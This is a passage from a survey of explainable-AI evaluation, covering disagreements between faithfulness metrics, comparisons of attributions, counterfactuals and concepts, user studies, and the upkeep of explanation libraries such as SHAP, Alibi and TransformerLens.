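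Some differences remained under equal conditions. At every layer, LRP scored well and RISE scored poorly. RISE hides random groups of pixels, so it credits pixels outside the correct picture when they happen to be visible together with pixels inside it. LRP's lead may come partly from the metric, because the grid test counts only positive relevance and the successful versions of LRP favour positive contributions.

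The comparison at equal layers shows that Grad-CAM may rank above Integrated Gradients because its maps come from the final layer rather than the pixels. It does not establish which layer users should choose. Maps from the final layer are easier to read but explain only a small part of the network, while maps from the pixels cover the whole network but are often too noisy to be useful.

### Poor tests or different qualities

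When metrics conflict, at least one of them may be a poor measure of faithfulness, or they may be measuring different qualities that are both called faithfulness. The evidence supports each explanation in different cases.

The edge detector's success is the clearest sign of a poor test. It uses no information about the network, so its map could be faithful only by luck, yet it was among the best when the test replaced the least important pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that any network would need.

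The same test also mishandled negative scores, which SHAP and gradient times input give to pixels that count against the class. It deleted these pixels first, as if they were the least important. Both methods then did worse than random deletion, although they did better than random on pictures that the network classified with less confidence.

Variation from picture to picture is weaker evidence that a test is poor. One method may be better for frogs and another for trucks, and a good metric should then rank the methods differently for each. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class of the picture.

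In other conflicts, neither explanation is mistaken. Suppose a loan model gives a score of 0.6 to anyone with a high income or high savings, and adds 0.3 for a clean payment record. An applicant who has all three gets 0.9. One explanation names income as the reason, and another names the payment record.

| Reason named | Output without that feature | Output with only that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 0.6 |
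| Payment record | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the named feature is deleted, and higher values are better. It is 0 for income and 0.3 for the payment record, so the payment record is the better explanation by this metric. Sufficiency is the fall when everything else is deleted, and lower values are better. Income does better here, with 0.3 against 0.6 for the payment record. Both calculations are correct. Deleting income doesn't lower the score because savings can replace it, but income alone supports more of the score than the payment record alone does.

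Shanklin and colleagues argue that many conflicts are of this kind. They treat faithfulness as a single requirement that leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They show that infidelity can also rank two explanations in the opposite order from either comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

Their argument does not justify every metric. In the loan example, someone can say in plain words what each metric measures and why a user might care. It is much harder to name a question about the network that an edge detector would answer correctly. Differences caused by the replacement colour are also hard to defend as differences in quality, unless the user has a reason to care about pictures with random dots rather than average-coloured ones.

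Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree. That gives readers more information. Averaging the scores would not solve the problem, however, because the average would mix good tests with bad ones and combine answers to different questions.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

When methods and metrics conflict, people can choose the combination that suits them. From Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, a supporter of gradient times input could cite the test that replaced the most important pixels with average colours. A supporter of SHAP could cite the test that used random colours, and a supporter of deep Taylor decomposition could cite the one that deleted the least important pixels first. Each could truthfully say that, on the same network and pictures, their favourite beat the other three methods on a published faithfulness metric.

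A new method that is no better than an old one would often beat it on at least one metric by chance. With an even chance of winning on each of five unrelated metrics, it has a 97% chance of winning on at least one.

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, list several ways to manipulate an evaluation, including adjusting its settings until the desired result appears and tuning explanations to score well without describing the model accurately. They cite research by Wickstrøm and colleagues on how metrics' many adjustable settings make this possible. Elangovan and Ting give an example from their own results, where a developer could report InceptionV3's overlap of 0.777 with LayerCAM and leave out the 0.643 with Grad-CAM++.

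Companies that have to explain their decisions have similar freedom. A lender who dislikes the main reason from one run of SHAP can run it again, and on data like Give Me Some Credit, that reason will often change. Patel cites earlier experiments in which ordinary data choices, such as grouping ages into bands, shifted SHAP's results. The same work included a warning that this could make a discriminatory model look neutral.

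A company can also choose among models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations from models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations usually agreed when the models were of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

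Both of those explanations may be faithful, because the models can reach the same classification in different ways. A better explanation method would not remove the difference. But if a company chooses between two equally accurate models partly by how acceptable their explanations look, the people affected will not know that the other model would have produced a different explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues cite legal research on the same danger, that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. These studies show plenty of opportunity for selective reporting, but they do not measure how often anyone does it on purpose. Selection without bad intent is better documented. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, about a third of participants' reasons for choosing an explanation were that it matched their intuition.

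### What would settle the matter

Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong about the model, so making them agree would not show that their explanations are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar results, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. This could spare users some confusion.

Another approach is to treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME explanations next to decision rules taken from the same random forest, so that experts can look for contradictions and check them against what they know about the subject. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without a background in explainable AI had trouble connecting the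 rules to the attributions. This can help people find a problem in the model or data, but subject knowledge cannot show which explanation is faithful, because the model may have learned something false.

Researchers could test the metrics themselves by taking a network whose workings they know and using each metric to score a correct explanation and several deliberately spoiled ones. A metric that gives a spoiled explanation the best score is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. If two metrics both put the correct explanation first but rank the spoiled ones differently, they probably penalise different kinds of error. Shanklin and colleagues cite a first step, a comparison of metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones.

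Every such test should include an edge detector and a random map. The correct answer would still depend on how researchers decide to share credit between features, so they would have to state that decision as well.

A test can sometimes settle a disagreement between methods without anyone knowing the full correct explanation. Rao and colleagues tested methods on a grid of pictures in which only one was connected to a class's score. When two pictures showed the same class, Grad-CAM at the final layer gave credit to both, although only one could affect the score. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input made almost no such errors. The test does not show whether a method picks the right pixels within the connected picture.

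When metrics measure different qualities, the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues consider the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for comparing lists of reasons of a fixed length by the average Shapley contribution of the listed features. The form of the notice, the rules on its content and the purpose of the law justify some choices in the procedure's design but leave others open. For example, if a notice gives four reasons, a metric doesn't have to reward ranking the tenth and eleventh features correctly.

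Any comparison also needs a measure of how much explanations vary when nothing has changed. Patel recommends repeating each explanation under identical conditions and counting a difference between conditions only if it is larger than the difference between repeats. One set of SHAP explanations for 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. At that rate, explaining the decision for one refused applicant would take only about ten seconds per run, and a lender could easily do five.

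To prevent selective reporting, researchers could choose the question, methods, layers, metrics and settings before they see any results, and publish every comparison they planned. Patel did much of this, fixing the settings, metrics, thresholds and random seeds in a file before examining the final results. The paper reported that the rankings barely moved, a finding that would have been easy to leave out.

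## Can explanations of different kinds be compared?

Most of the tests described so far compare one attribution with another. A deletion test, for example, needs a score for every feature, which neither a counterfactual nor TCAV provides. Researchers have tried several ways to compare different kinds of explanation, but even counterfactuals are hard to compare with one another, and so are concept-based explanations.

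### Comparing counterfactuals with one another

A good counterfactual changes the model's decision, stays close to the original case, alters few features and describes a case that could really occur. These aims often conflict. Suppose every feature of a loan application runs from 0 to 1. One counterfactual raises income by 0.30. Another raises income by 0.10, savings by 0.10 and time in the job by 0.05, a total of 0.25. Raising income alone alters fewer features, but the three smaller changes stay closer to the original application. If applicants with higher incomes nearly always have lower debts, a search for realistic cases might lower debt as well.

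*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 counterfactual methods on three datasets. It scored how realistic a counterfactual was by the fraction of the five nearest data points that the model also gave the desired outcome. It called a change redundant if reversing that change alone did not bring back the old decision.

The table shows some of their results for a neural network that predicts from US census data whether someone has a high income. AR-LIME approximates the model with LIME and solves for the smallest change. DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals at once, and Growing Spheres tries random cases at increasing distances. CLUE uses a generative model to keep its results realistic.

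| Method | Share of cases with a changed decision | Redundant changes | Neighbours with the desired outcome | Forbidden changes, such as age | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 1.59 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 3.77 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.50 | 4.45 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 15.72 |
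| CLUE | 1.00 | 8.05 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 2.70 |

AR-LIME made no redundant changes, but it changed the decision in only 28% of cases here and 7% on the Give Me Some Credit data. It may have succeeded only on easy cases, which would make its perfect redundancy score hard to compare with DiCE's. CLUE's results had the most support from their neighbours but included about eight redundant changes. Among the methods that account for links between features, CLUE and a similar method, REVISE, made the smallest changes overall but altered the most features. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that no method was best overall.

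The measures can be misleading. If a counterfactual raises both income and savings when either would have been enough, both changes count as redundant, although only one can be dropped. The neighbour score depends on how common good outcomes are. In the Give Me Some Credit data, 93% of borrowers have no serious payment problems, so a counterfactual will probably have favourable neighbours almost wherever it falls in the data. CLUE and REVISE both scored a perfect 1.00 on this data. The method by Wachter and colleagues also could not keep a person's age or sex fixed in this benchmark, which helps explain its forbidden changes.

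People do not always prefer the closest counterfactual. A small numerical change can take a lot of effort. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which the counterfactual that 20 crowd-workers preferred matched the one chosen for closeness in only 63.81% of cases. A model of how people weigh the options predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy.

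### Concepts that change with the example pictures

Concept-based explanations depend on which example pictures are used to produce them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene-recognition network with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. A simple method that links concepts to predictions explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but by plaything and road when it used Pascal.

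Another method labels single neurons with the concepts that activate them most. For 60 of 123 neurons, the labels were very different depending on whether the method used the ADE20k or Pascal image collection. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions that the two collections produced for 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Both sets of directions could still be used to separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it accurately, so that check would not have exposed the difference. One likely cause is that the collections contain different proportions of things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

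Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the model's training data. They admit this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels. In the hospital example, engineers who borrowed pictures of metal markers from another hospital might get a different score from those who used pictures from their own hospital.

The network may also not use the named concepts at all. For the class "bathroom", one method's top five concepts were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder for a simple classifier to recognise than the bathroom itself. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by first recognising screen doors if bathrooms are much easier for it to recognise. The concepts may just tend to appear in pictures of bathrooms.

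### Turning counterfactuals into attributions

One way to compare different kinds is to convert one into the other. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, generate several counterfactuals for a case and score each feature by how often it changes. With $n$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for an input $x$, feature $j$ receives

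$$s_j = \frac{\text{number of counterfactuals in which } c_{ij} \neq x_j}{n}$$

If three of four counterfactuals change income and two change debt, income scores 0.75 and debt 0.5. A program can then compare these scores with those from LIME or SHAP.

The conversion discards most of what an applicant would want to know, and an applicant couldn't work out from scores of 0.75 and 0.5 how to get the loan. A £1,000 rise in income counts the same as a £30,000 rise, and a rise counts the same as a fall. When there are many features, the scores also don't show which changes belong together.

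The two kinds of score also measure different things, as an example adapted from the same paper shows. A model outputs yes if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1, so the total is 0.55. LIME or SHAP would give $x_1$ much more credit because of its larger weight, but lowering $x_2$ alone to 0.49 changes the output to no. Counterfactuals are used to find features whose values are necessary for the decision. Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring whether a feature's value is sufficient to produce it.

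They compared the scores on three datasets about income and credit. On the German credit data, with 20 features, the correlation between DiCE's converted scores and those from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and could turn negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. On LendingClub, where the lender's grade for the loan dominates the prediction, all the methods gave that grade a high score.

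Differences between methods of the same kind also contribute to the low correlation. On the German credit data, the counterfactual method by Wachter and colleagues agreed less with DiCE, which also produces counterfactuals, than with LIME and SHAP. DiCE is designed to find varied counterfactuals, so it changes features that a search for the closest one would leave unchanged. The converted score therefore depends on which counterfactual method is used and how many counterfactuals it produces.

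Mothilal and colleagues also used counterfactuals to test attributions directly. They let a program change only one of the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and recorded how often it could find a counterfactual. On the German credit data, it succeeded less than half the time for each of the top three features, but almost every time with the 17 other features. When they then held a top feature fixed and let everything else change, the program still nearly always found counterfactuals on two of the three datasets.

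I would not read this as showing that LIME and SHAP were wrong.

Changing seventeen features together can alter a decision in many more ways than changing one, and few single features in a large model could block every alternative. Still, the test shows that changing the feature an attribution ranks as "most important" rarely changes the decision.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a common scale for comparing explanations, using computer-generated cartoon birds. Its 50,500 pictures show 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can redraw a bird without its beak and record how far the network's score for the species falls. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an image unlike those used in training, as covering part of a photograph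 with a black square would.

A small conversion rule turns each explanation into scores for the five parts. For a heatmap, the rule adds up the attribution on each part. One of the metrics is then $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between these scores and the actual falls. If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and ranks the rest correctly, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the metric is 0.95. A random order would average 0.5.

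Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with different networks, but the order of some methods changed between networks. All the methods were weak at ranking parts by importance, even when they found the right ones.

The 24 combinations on the common scale include only heatmap methods and one network, ProtoPNet, whose explanations show similar patches from training pictures. Hesse and colleagues tested a counterfactual method separately, with a different measure. That method shows which regions of one bird to swap with regions of another to change the predicted species. Even when two birds differed in a single part and faced the same way, it proposed an average of 1.65 swaps between mismatched parts, such as an eye and a neck.

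Hesse and colleagues say that comparisons between different kinds of explanation are "not absolutely fair", because there may be no single correct rule for turning an explanation into part scores. They also doubt that one overall score is enough. TCAV would be especially hard to include because it gives no scores for the parts of an individual bird.

### Can people predict the model?

Another approach leaves the explanations as they are and measures their effect on people. If an explanation helps someone understand a model, that person should get better at predicting the model's outputs. In principle, this test can cover every kind of explanation.

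*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared different kinds of explanation in a study with 32 students. It tested LIME, a rule-based method called Anchor, a method that shows step by step how an input could change until the decision flips, a method based on similar examples, and a combination of all four. The methods explained models that classified film reviews and predicted incomes.

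In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In another test, they saw a case and its output and predicted the output for an altered version of that case. The model got half of the cases wrong, so knowing the right answer was not enough to predict its output.

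Hase and Bansal found two clear improvements in 2,166 responses. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points (margin of error ±8.8), and the example-based method raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.53 points (±8.6). The step-by-step counterfactual method gained 5.27 points on the income data, but its margin was ±10.1, so it may have helped as much as LIME or not at all. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, and about one of them would pass the usual significance test by chance even if no explanation helped. These results are therefore not enough to rank the kinds of explanation. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

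Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants, but tested only attributions. Participants saw pictures with the network's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new pictures without heatmaps. A heatmap in the test could have given away the answer. The usefulness score is participants' accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them, averaged over three sessions, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

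| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky network relied on the background, such as snow, and a heatmap can show that at a glance. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network used but not what it detected there, which is little use when both animals have similar ears and snouts. Scores on a deletion test did not predict how useful a method was to people, and some of the highest-scoring methods helped least. The study covered only six methods and three tasks, so this is a reason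 for caution about deletion scores but does not establish a general rule.

Concepts can be used to describe what a network detected in a picture, but there is little evidence that this helps. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to pick which of four classes a network had predicted. People shown explanations made of eight concepts were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example pictures of each class. Accuracy varied widely between people in both groups, and those using concepts took longer, averaging 17.4 seconds per picture compared with 11.6.

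Format also matters within a single kind of explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that ordinary counterfactuals had no statistically significant effect on people's understanding of a model, while counterfactuals that gave a range of values did. A range of incomes tells an applicant more than a single income of £45,000 does. The result of an experiment comparing counterfactuals with attributions could therefore depend on which format the researchers chose.

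### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compares concepts, attributions and written justifications this way on the same text-classification tasks. With three of the four language models, explanations brought small gains, and concepts generally did best.

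The language models seemed to get most of their answers without the explanations. On several datasets, they matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the class names. Half of the test cases were the classifier's mistakes, so a model that always chose the correct class would have matched it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a language model has to match at least 40% of the mistakes, presumably because both misclassify the same difficult texts.

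Hiding the class names forces the language model to learn what "Class_0" means from the examples and explanations. But when Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class, pairing "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon", it scored higher than every real concept method. An explanation can therefore get the top score by giving away the class name, even if it reveals nothing about how the classifier works.

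### Describing all kinds in the same terms

GFGE is Zhong's scheme for describing explanations of every kind. It divides the process of producing an explanation into five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, an optional post-hoc analysis, and combining the results. A diagram shows which step feeds into which. The scheme does not convert or score explanations.

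A record of each method's steps would be most useful for methods that mix kinds of explanation. AR-LIME, for example, produces counterfactuals, but only after LIME has replaced the model with a linear approximation. The record would show this replacement, which may explain AR-LIME's 7% success rate on the credit data, since a change that works on the approximation may not work on the model.

Zhong says the work tests how well the scheme can describe methods, "not the empirical quality of generated explanations". A complete record does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it. GFGE can help researchers decide whether two explanations answer the same question, but researchers need another method to find out which answers it better.

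### Is usefulness a fair common measure?

Usefulness is therefore the only measure here that researchers have tried on attributions, counterfactuals and concepts alike. It also fits the purpose of explanations, which is to help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues want more studies of how well explanations support specific tasks. But an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and they regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases.

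Suppose a loan model relies on postcodes, and richer people tend to live in certain postcodes. People told that the model relies on income could predict most of its decisions correctly, but they would be wrong about an applicant who got a pay rise without moving house. Asking people about altered cases, as Hase and Bansal did, would expose the error, because income could change while the postcode stayed the same. But altered cases can unfairly favour counterfactual explanations, because someone who has just read that an income of £45,000 would be enough for approval can predict the decision at £46,000 without understanding the model.

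In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely an explanation's usefulness follows its faithfulness. They invented a classifier of wavy lines with a known rule and showed 200 people highlighted regions that overlapped the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%.

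A prediction test can therefore detect badly wrong explanations but may miss smaller errors. Some participants also predicted well but then described the wrong rule, so predicting well is not enough for an auditor who has to state what a model relies on.

Faithfulness needs its own test, and people cannot provide one by judging whether an explanation looks right. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, when a heatmap looks odd, a person cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. A fair comparison between different kinds of explanation would start with a task that real users have, check each explanation for faithfulness with a metric suited to its kind, and make sure none of them contains the answer. The result would apply to that task and that way of displaying the explanations.

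Finding a planted fault is a promising task, because researchers know the right answer and engineers can attempt it with all three kinds of explanation. Researchers could train an X-ray classifier to rely on metal markers, confirm this by removing the markers, and count how many engineers discover the problem with each kind. With TCAV, they would have to avoid asking engineers to examine a concept called "metal marker", since that would give the fault away. Colin and colleagues describe a similar earlier experiment, in which people looked for the features that biased a model trained on artificial pictures. Neither the counterfactual nor the concept-based explanations helped them more than no explanation.

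## Do shared libraries make maintenance cheaper?

A common interface reduces the number of connections developers have to write between models and methods. Someone still has to repair those connections when the underlying software changes. A shared library should reduce this work too, because one repair serves every user, but users then depend on the library's maintainers to make it.

### How explanation code breaks

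An explanation program usually relies on several other packages. For example, NumPy handles arrays of numbers, PyTorch or TensorFlow runs the network, and Matplotlib draws the charts. Each package has its own developers, who release new versions on their own schedule.

LIME is fairly well protected from changes to a model's code because it needs only the model's outputs. Methods that read a network's internal layers also depend on the layers' names and the format of each layer's output. Model developers can change either without affecting any prediction.

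*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives an example from Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of language models. Layers of Llama and Qwen models used to return their activations inside a tuple, a kind of container, but since version 4.54 they have returned the activations directly. If a script runs eight texts through a model and takes the first item of a layer's result, it used to get the activations for all eight texts and now gets only those for the first. No error message appears, because an array also has a first item. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

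Other changes stop the program at once. *Release v5.6.0*, the notes for an April 2026 Transformers update, warns that code calling one internal attention function in the old way will break. A crash takes time to fix, but a silent error can end up in a published result. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, SHAP computed wrong values for tree models from newer versions of scikit-learn when data were missing, until an update in March 2025 corrected the error.

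A library that wraps another library also inherits its problems. Alibi, for example, gets KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP from the SHAP package. *Recent Releases of alibi* on ecosyste.ms shows that Alibi's developers fixed an incompatibility with NumPy 1.24 in their own code in March 2023. They did not officially support that NumPy version until July, nearly four months later, when they could adopt a compatible SHAP release.

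Alibi's developers limit which versions of other packages it accepts, to prevent surprises. They then have to test new versions and raise the limits one at a time. Between January 2022 and January 2024, they raised the TensorFlow limit at least six times.

Users may have to retrain their models when a library falls too far behind the framework they use. When Hanussek and colleagues built their demonstration service in 2021, AI Explainability 360 and another library, iNNvestigate, did not support TensorFlow 2.0 models. Gaps like this led the team to warn about retraining, which can cost far more than rewriting the explanation code and produces a different model from the one the user wanted to explain.

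### SHAP's repairs and its change of format

By 2023, volunteers were maintaining a fork (a separate copy) of SHAP. SHAP's developers merged it back into the main project that year, in version 0.42.0. According to SHAP's *Releases*, the fork included updates for newer versions of numba, NumPy, IPython, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. The volunteers had also fixed failing tests and added support for Python 3.11.

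The amount of routine work done outside the main project suggests its maintainers had not been keeping up. But after the merge, everyone who installed the new version got the fixes, and so did libraries that wrap SHAP.

Alibi's developers also helped SHAP. In September 2022, they advised users to install an older version of Matplotlib because SHAP's charts failed with version 3.6.0. The developer who published most of Alibi's releases contributed a fix to SHAP itself, released in version 0.42.1 the following year. Supporters of shared libraries have this kind of saving in mind, although users waited many months for the fix.

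A later improvement to SHAP created work for users. Before version 0.45.0, released on 8 March 2024, SHAP returned a list of results for models with several outputs. It now returns a single array, to match the format of the models' own outputs.

Suppose a model sorts 100 loan applicants into two classes using 14 features. The old result was a list of two tables, one per class, so `values[1]` held the attributions of all 100 applicants for the second class. In the new array, `values[1]` holds the second applicant's attributions for both classes. A script written for the old format may crash or continue with the wrong numbers.

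According to a report in SHAP's *Issues* from 20 March 2024, the update had broken a PyTorch example in SHAP's own documentation. The developers had listed the new format under "Breaking changes", but the version number did not indicate a breaking change. According to SHAP's *Contributing guidelines*, the project has never made a major release, so a change that breaks users' code can arrive in what looks like a routine update.

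The new format removed an inconsistency that users would otherwise have had to handle themselves, but at least one other remained. In March 2026, the developers were still clarifying that the shape of the results for two-class tree models depends on the type of model.

Users can avoid such changes by staying on an old version, but only for a while. SHAP drops support for each Python version three years after its release, and for each core package version after two years. Users who don't upgrade also miss corrections, such as the one for missing data.

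The notes for version 0.45.0 also included an appeal for more maintainers. The next day, a developer reported that SHAP's tests were failing with TensorFlow 2.16 because of a conflict between Transformers and Keras 3. SHAP gained support for TensorFlow 2.16 and Keras 3 on 27 June, 110 days after the report.

SHAP has since attracted more help. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, lists 32 first-time contributors. However, many of their changes were small, such as spelling corrections, and someone still had to review them.

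### Alibi's new licence

Seldon, the company behind Alibi, used to let anyone use the library for free, including in commercial products. On 22 January 2024, it announced a new licence for all future versions (Seldon, 2024). The code remained public, but anyone running it on models in production now had to pay. Seldon said the price no longer matched the software's value, and that it wanted to reduce the threat of others benefiting from its work.

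According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, the new terms start with version 0.9.5, and non-profit educational institutions may still use the library in production for free, though not commercially. Each version returns to the old licence after four years, so version 0.9.5 will become free for everyone in January 2028.

A business could keep using version 0.9.4 under the old licence, but it would have to make later repairs itself or help maintain a fork. Paying customers got the right to use newer versions, but few have been released. As of February 2026, the latest listed was 0.9.6, from April 2024. That version supports only SHAP releases earlier than 0.46.0, the first to support NumPy 2, so anyone who uses SHAP through Alibi cannot officially move to NumPy 2.

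The records do not show whether the new licence slowed development or whether Seldon was already doing less work on Alibi. Either way, businesses that had built on a free common interface were exposed to one company's decision.

### Other general-purpose libraries

Salesforce's OmniXAI is harder to judge. Between July 2024 and April 2025, ecosyste.ms recorded no changes to the library's code, while OpenTrain AI, a directory of research code, lists one on 2 June 2026. The project still receives some attention, but that change could be anything from an important fix to a corrected typo.

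The developers of two smaller libraries archived them in 2025. People can still download and copy an archived project, but they cannot submit fixes to it. OpenVINO's *Releases* shows that OpenVINO XAI was archived on 17 September, less than a year after a release that added support for PyTorch models and several quality metrics. The software company SoftwareMill archived its library FoXAI on 24 October, according to SoftwareMill's *Releases*.

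If a shared library closes, researchers who built on it may have to move to another one and learn a new set of calls. A popular library is less likely to disappear without a successor, as the SHAP fork suggests, but many libraries never become that popular.

### Rewriting or wrapping language models

Libraries for studying the insides of language models have the same problem at a faster pace. *pypi transformers 5.0.0* announced the first major version of Transformers in five years, on 26 January 2026, with 1,200 changes since the previous release. This version ended support for TensorFlow and left PyTorch as the only framework, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* lists version 5.22.0 on 29 October, or about one new numbered release every two weeks.

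Layer names also vary between models. For example, the layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 but at `model.layers` in Llama.

Until 2026, the library TransformerLens rewrote every supported model in a single standard form, so researchers could run the same script on all of them. Changes in Hugging Face's code also could not break the rewritten versions. But developers had to reimplement each new type of model, and their version could differ from the original. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists corrections from 2024 for the Bloom family of models, which had produced strange outputs with one setting.

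*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions. Unlike them, version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, wraps Hugging Face's own code. Developers write one adapter for each architecture, which tells the library where to find standard parts such as the attention layers. Version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families at the launch of version 2.0.

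NNsight has wrapped the original models from the start. It gives researchers access to the inputs, outputs and gradients of every part of a PyTorch model, as *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains. But it keeps each model's own layer names. Dumas's library nnterp adds standard names on top of NNsight, so the same script can run on more than 50 model variants.

| Library | When a new type of model appears | When Hugging Face changes an existing model |
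|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Developers rewrite the model and compare it with the original | The rewritten model still runs but may no longer match the original |
| TransformerLens 3 | Developers write and test an adapter | The adapter may need repair |
| NNsight | Users look up the new layer names | Users' scripts may need repair |
| nnterp | Developers or users add a renaming rule if the names are unfamiliar | The renaming rule may need repair |

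Wrapping reduces the work for each new model, but the library can still break when Hugging Face changes its code. nnterp therefore runs tests whenever a user loads a model, checking, for example, that layer outputs have the expected shape and that changing an activation changes the model's output. The tests caught the silent change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. Dumas warns that subtle bugs can still get through. Access to attention probabilities is especially fragile, because it depends on the name of a temporary variable inside Hugging Face's code.

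An adapter also takes some work. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, developers should register it in four places, write tests and compare its results with the original model's. Small differences could be rounding errors or bugs, so developers repeat the comparison with more precise numbers. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding, and if it stays the same, there is a bug.

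Changing approach added maintenance work because the project now contains both systems, and developers usually have to make matching changes in each. According to the contributing guide, drift between the two is a steady source of bugs, and an important set of tests for the old system is switched off, so changes to that system get much less testing than usual.

Users also have to be careful when they switch to the new system. The old system adjusted a model's weights on loading, which preserved its predictions but changed its internal activations. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the new system leaves the weights alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. A researcher who forgets this call could get different activations than before for the same model and text.

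### Coding agents

AI coding agents have begun to do some of this work. GitCode's copy of TransformerLens shows a single set of changes that added more than 25 adapters in 2026, with Claude Fable 5 as co-author. That is more than half the number of architectures supported when version 3.0 launched a few months earlier.

The agent's work also uncovered older bugs in the shared code. One involved dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and should be inactive afterwards. TransformerLens's wrappers were stuck in training mode, so for models with dropout, the same text could produce different results each time. Adding one model exposed the bug, and fixing the shared code corrected it for every affected model.

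The adapters still need checking. Many passed their tests only on tiny versions of the models, some with random weights. Larger versions, including two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, still needed testing on more powerful hardware.

SHAP has also credited agents with repairs. Microsoft's Copilot updated a test to work with version 3.0 of the data package pandas, and Claude helped rewrite the code that connects SHAP's Python and C++ parts. SHAP accepts changes written by language models, but its guidelines require contributors to understand every line. The stated reason is that most of the work on a feature comes after the project accepts it, so human maintainers need to understand the code thoroughly.

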